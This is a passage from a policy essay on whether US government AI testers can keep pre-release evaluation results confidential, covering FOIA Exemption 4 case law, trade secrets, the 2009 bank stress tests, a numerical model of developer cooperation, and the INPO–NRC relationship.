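Suppose that CAISI tested Heron 2, the hypothetical model from the previous section, and that someone requests the test file after the model's launch. The file contains the developer's private notes on how the model's safeguards work and CAISI's finding that the model solved 24 of 40 hacking challenges.

The notes are clearly confidential under *Critical Mass*, because the developer supplied them voluntarily, as part of voluntary testing, and developers don't customarily publish such notes.

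*Argus Leader* leads to the same answer by a slightly different route, which the Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* breaks into three questions:

1. Does the developer keep the notes private? If not, they aren't confidential. Here it does.
2. Did CAISI promise, openly or by implication, to keep them private? If so, they are confidential.
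3. If it made no promise, did it indicate that it would publish them? If it didn't, they are still confidential.

An agency that doesn't say whether it will publish information therefore protects the company. If the agency announces in advance that it will publish something, however, the company normally can't claim to have supplied it in confidence, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. CAISI could use this rule by listing in its agreements what it will release after launch. But the June executive order calls for nondisclosure terms.

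The score of 24 out of 40 is different because CAISI produced it. Courts have held that information the government generates itself is not "obtained from a person", according to the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4. The closest match is a 1969 ruling on Veterans Administration tests of hearing aids. Manufacturers supplied the hearing aids, but government staff tested them with government equipment, so the exemption did not cover the results.

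A developer could cite other rulings. In 2004, an appeals court let the Agriculture Department withhold its inspectors' observations of a company's raisins, including their weight and colour. More recently, courts protected comments by aviation officials from which readers could have inferred what an aircraft manufacturer had told them. CAISI's score looks more like the hearing-aid results, especially if CAISI ran its own tests on its own computers. The resemblance would be weaker if the tests ran on the developer's servers, with its engineers adjusting the model.

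| Record in the Heron 2 file | Who produced it | Does Exemption 4 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on how the safeguards work | Developer | Almost certainly |
| The developer's own unpublished test results | Developer | Probably |
| Request to launch on schedule | Developer | Probably, at least for its business plans |
| Score of 24 out of 40 | CAISI | Probably not |
| Description of the weakness | CAISI, perhaps using the developer's notes | Only for parts that reveal what the notes say |
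| Decision not to oppose the launch | Government | Not for the decision itself |

If CAISI lost on Exemption 4, it would not have to release everything. Another exemption protects internal drafts and advice, and security exemptions might cover the exploit. A separate law on joint research may matter more. A federal laboratory working with a company under a cooperative research and development agreement can treat some of its own results as if the company had supplied them, and withhold them for up to five years. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson who called the deals with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding, but that label doesn't settle whether the joint research law applies.

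The government may be able to withhold even the names of participating companies. In 2015, a court allowed the Department of Homeland Security to withhold the names of companies in a pilot security programme because disclosure could have affected their business. That ruling may help the White House resist Protect Democracy's request for names, but it would not help it withhold the names of companies that have already announced their participation.

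*Argus Leader* also limits what a compulsory testing law would achieve. Before 2019, material that a company had to hand over got weaker protection from disclosure than material it volunteered. Now both can be kept confidential on the same terms, so Congress would have to require publication as well as testing.

### Trade secrets and test scores

Developers have real secrets that a tester could expose. A report on how someone defeated a model's safeguards might reveal which requests trigger a filter, how the filter works and what the company trained it on. Before launch, even the model's name and release date could help a rival.

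A score reveals much less. In FOIA cases, the leading definition of a trade secret covers plans, formulas, processes and devices used to make a product. In 2001, the appeals court in Washington held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets, because they described the finished product and not how the company made it. A model's success rate on hacking challenges is similar. Once the model is on sale, a rival can pay for access and measure it.

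The score could still count as confidential commercial information, a broader category, if the developer had supplied it. But that category has limits too. In 2023, the same appeals court ruled that information is not commercial merely because disclosing it would have commercial consequences. A lower court had earlier held that damage to a company's reputation isn't enough either. By that reasoning, a report that a developer's safeguards failed in ten minutes wouldn't qualify just because it made the developer look bad.

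The outside report on the Hugging Face attack supports this distinction. OpenAI cut training details from it, but readers could still learn what the agents had done. It is harder to decide who should check the redactions. Before the NRC will withhold a reactor owner's trade secret, the owner has to swear in an affidavit that disclosure would cause harm. Requiring a similar affidavit from an AI developer would at least make the developer explain why the information should be withheld.

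### Results that move markets

A developer might also worry that a rough early result would cut its value by billions or frighten customers needlessly. Bank regulators had a more serious version of this worry in 2009. They normally keep their examinations confidential because bad news about a bank can start a run, in which depositors and lenders all try to withdraw their money at once.

That spring, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated how the 19 largest American bank companies would cope with a deeper recession. On May 7, they published the results for each company by name. They estimated that the group could lose about $600 billion by the end of 2010 and told ten of the companies to raise about $75 billion in capital between them. Bank of America's share was almost $34 billion.

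No run followed. In "The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity" (2010), economists Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied how share prices responded. Investors had mostly guessed which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Banks with unexpectedly large capital gaps tended to lose value, while those with unexpectedly small gaps tended to gain. The results therefore moved prices mainly by correcting them. By November, nine of the ten companies had raised the capital they needed.

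This evidence is limited in two ways. The Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately, so a bad result didn't mean collapse. Investors also believed the figures, which isn't guaranteed. A published test can mislead people badly if it is too easy. In July 2010, European regulators published their own tests, which both Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. By November, Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

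The published American results did not show how the regulators had reached them either. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Federal Reserve had reduced several of the capital gaps after the banks objected, and that its first figure for Bank of America had been more than $50 billion. Some of the banks' objections may have been sound, but outsiders saw only the final figures, so they couldn't tell whether the Fed had corrected errors or done the banks favours.

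AI developers have a weaker claim to secrecy than banks do. A bank can fail because people think it will, but a model doesn't become less safe when customers leave. The concern that published results could mislead buyers is more reasonable, because testers may have examined an early version or switched off safeguards that customers will have. Evaluators can address this by waiting until launch to publish and stating exactly which version they tested. Confidentiality also creates a market problem, because officials and favoured customers may know about a serious flaw that ordinary investors and buyers don't.

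### Would developers stop cooperating?

The most serious commercial argument against disclosure is that developers will refuse testing if they expect the results to become public. Invented numbers help show when developers would refuse.

Suppose that private testing is worth $7 million to a developer, after the cost of staff time, because it gets expert advice and official goodwill. A good published result brings in another $2 million in sales, and a bad one loses $20 million. If q is the chance of a bad result, the value of testing with publication is, in millions,

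7 + 2 × (1 − q) − 20 × q = 9 − 22q.

The developer agrees if q is below about 41%. Suppose also that waiting to publish a bad result until after a repair would cut the loss from $20 million to $8 million. The table compares a careful developer, who has a 20% chance of a bad result, with a careless one, who has a 50% chance.

| Terms | Cost of refusing | Value to careful developer | Value to careless developer | Who refuses? |
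|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, confidential | $0 | $7.0m | $7.0m | Nobody |
| Voluntary, published at launch | $0 | $4.6m | −$2.0m | The careless developer |
| Voluntary, published after repair | $0 | $7.0m | $4.0m | Nobody |
| Voluntary, published at launch, refusals listed | $4m in lost trust | $4.6m | −$2.0m | Nobody |
| Compulsory, published at launch | $50m in lost sales | $4.6m | −$2.0m | Nobody |

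The second row is the most worrying, because the developer whose model most needs testing declines to take part when results are published. Judging by the next two rows, a government could avoid this without making testing compulsory, either by delaying publication until repairs are made or by making refusals public.

Compulsion guarantees testers access to the model, but not much help with it. Suppose the careless developer could send an engineer to guide the testers, which would raise their chance of finding a weakness from 50% to 70%. If finding one early saves the company $10 million in later trouble, the visit is worth $2 million when results are confidential. If results are published at launch, each extra discovery also turns a good result into a bad one, which costs the company $22 million. The visit then loses it $2.4 million, so it would obey the law but not send the engineer. This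 is Rees's point about candour, and the best argument for some confidentiality even under a compulsory system. If results were published after repair, the visit would roughly break even. A law could also require specific kinds of help.

The real numbers are unknown, but developers' behaviour gives some idea of them. Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the American testers after the public reports of late 2024, one of which exposed weak safeguards in Claude. Axios reported, though, that the government had since renegotiated their agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up after those reports and a harsher one on DeepSeek had been published. By May 2026, every major American developer was taking part, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) describes CAISI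 as a trusted resource for leading developers and praises its public work in the same passage.

OpenAI evidently kept cooperating with UK AISI after the institute's August 2026 incident report, since the institute published new results on OpenAI's models in September and December.

This is good evidence that developers will tolerate some publication, but it doesn't show that they would tolerate full publication. Both institutes kept most results private, and developers could reasonably expect that to continue. Some developers may also have kept cooperating because they feared what the government would do if they stopped.

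Confidentiality doesn't guarantee cooperation. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet given UK AISI access to their models before release, although AISI had not yet published any results on models. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several new reactor companies are reluctant to join INPO, even though it still promises secrecy.

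### The regulator beside INPO

INPO's secrecy is easier to accept because the NRC has always protected the public too. If INPO keeps quiet about a problem, the NRC can investigate with its own inspectors, publish what they find and, if necessary, revoke the plant's licence. In 2009, most plants got the equivalent of three or more full-time NRC inspectors, according to Stoneturn, a consultancy that studied worker safety in the industry.

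The two bodies also depended on each other. INPO had privately criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years without getting enough change. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO probably understood the company's failings better than the NRC did, but its private warnings had much more force once a public regulator had closed the plant.

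The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill thought the oil industry could learn from INPO, but it did not suggest that a private body could replace a regulator. Its *Safety is not proprietary* called for the industry to reform itself alongside more effective government oversight.

AI developers could set up a body like INPO. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already helps its members share information about threats, but it doesn't inspect or grade them. Developers have less reason than reactor owners to police each other, since they have no shared insurance pool that would make them pay for a rival's accident, and they may gain customers when a rival fails. Still, a private body whose staff could speak frankly to engineers might find problems that official testers miss.

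CAISI is a poor candidate for that role because it is part of the government. If it keeps its findings as confidential as INPO's, it will be doing INPO's job, and no federal agency will do for AI what the NRC does for nuclear power.
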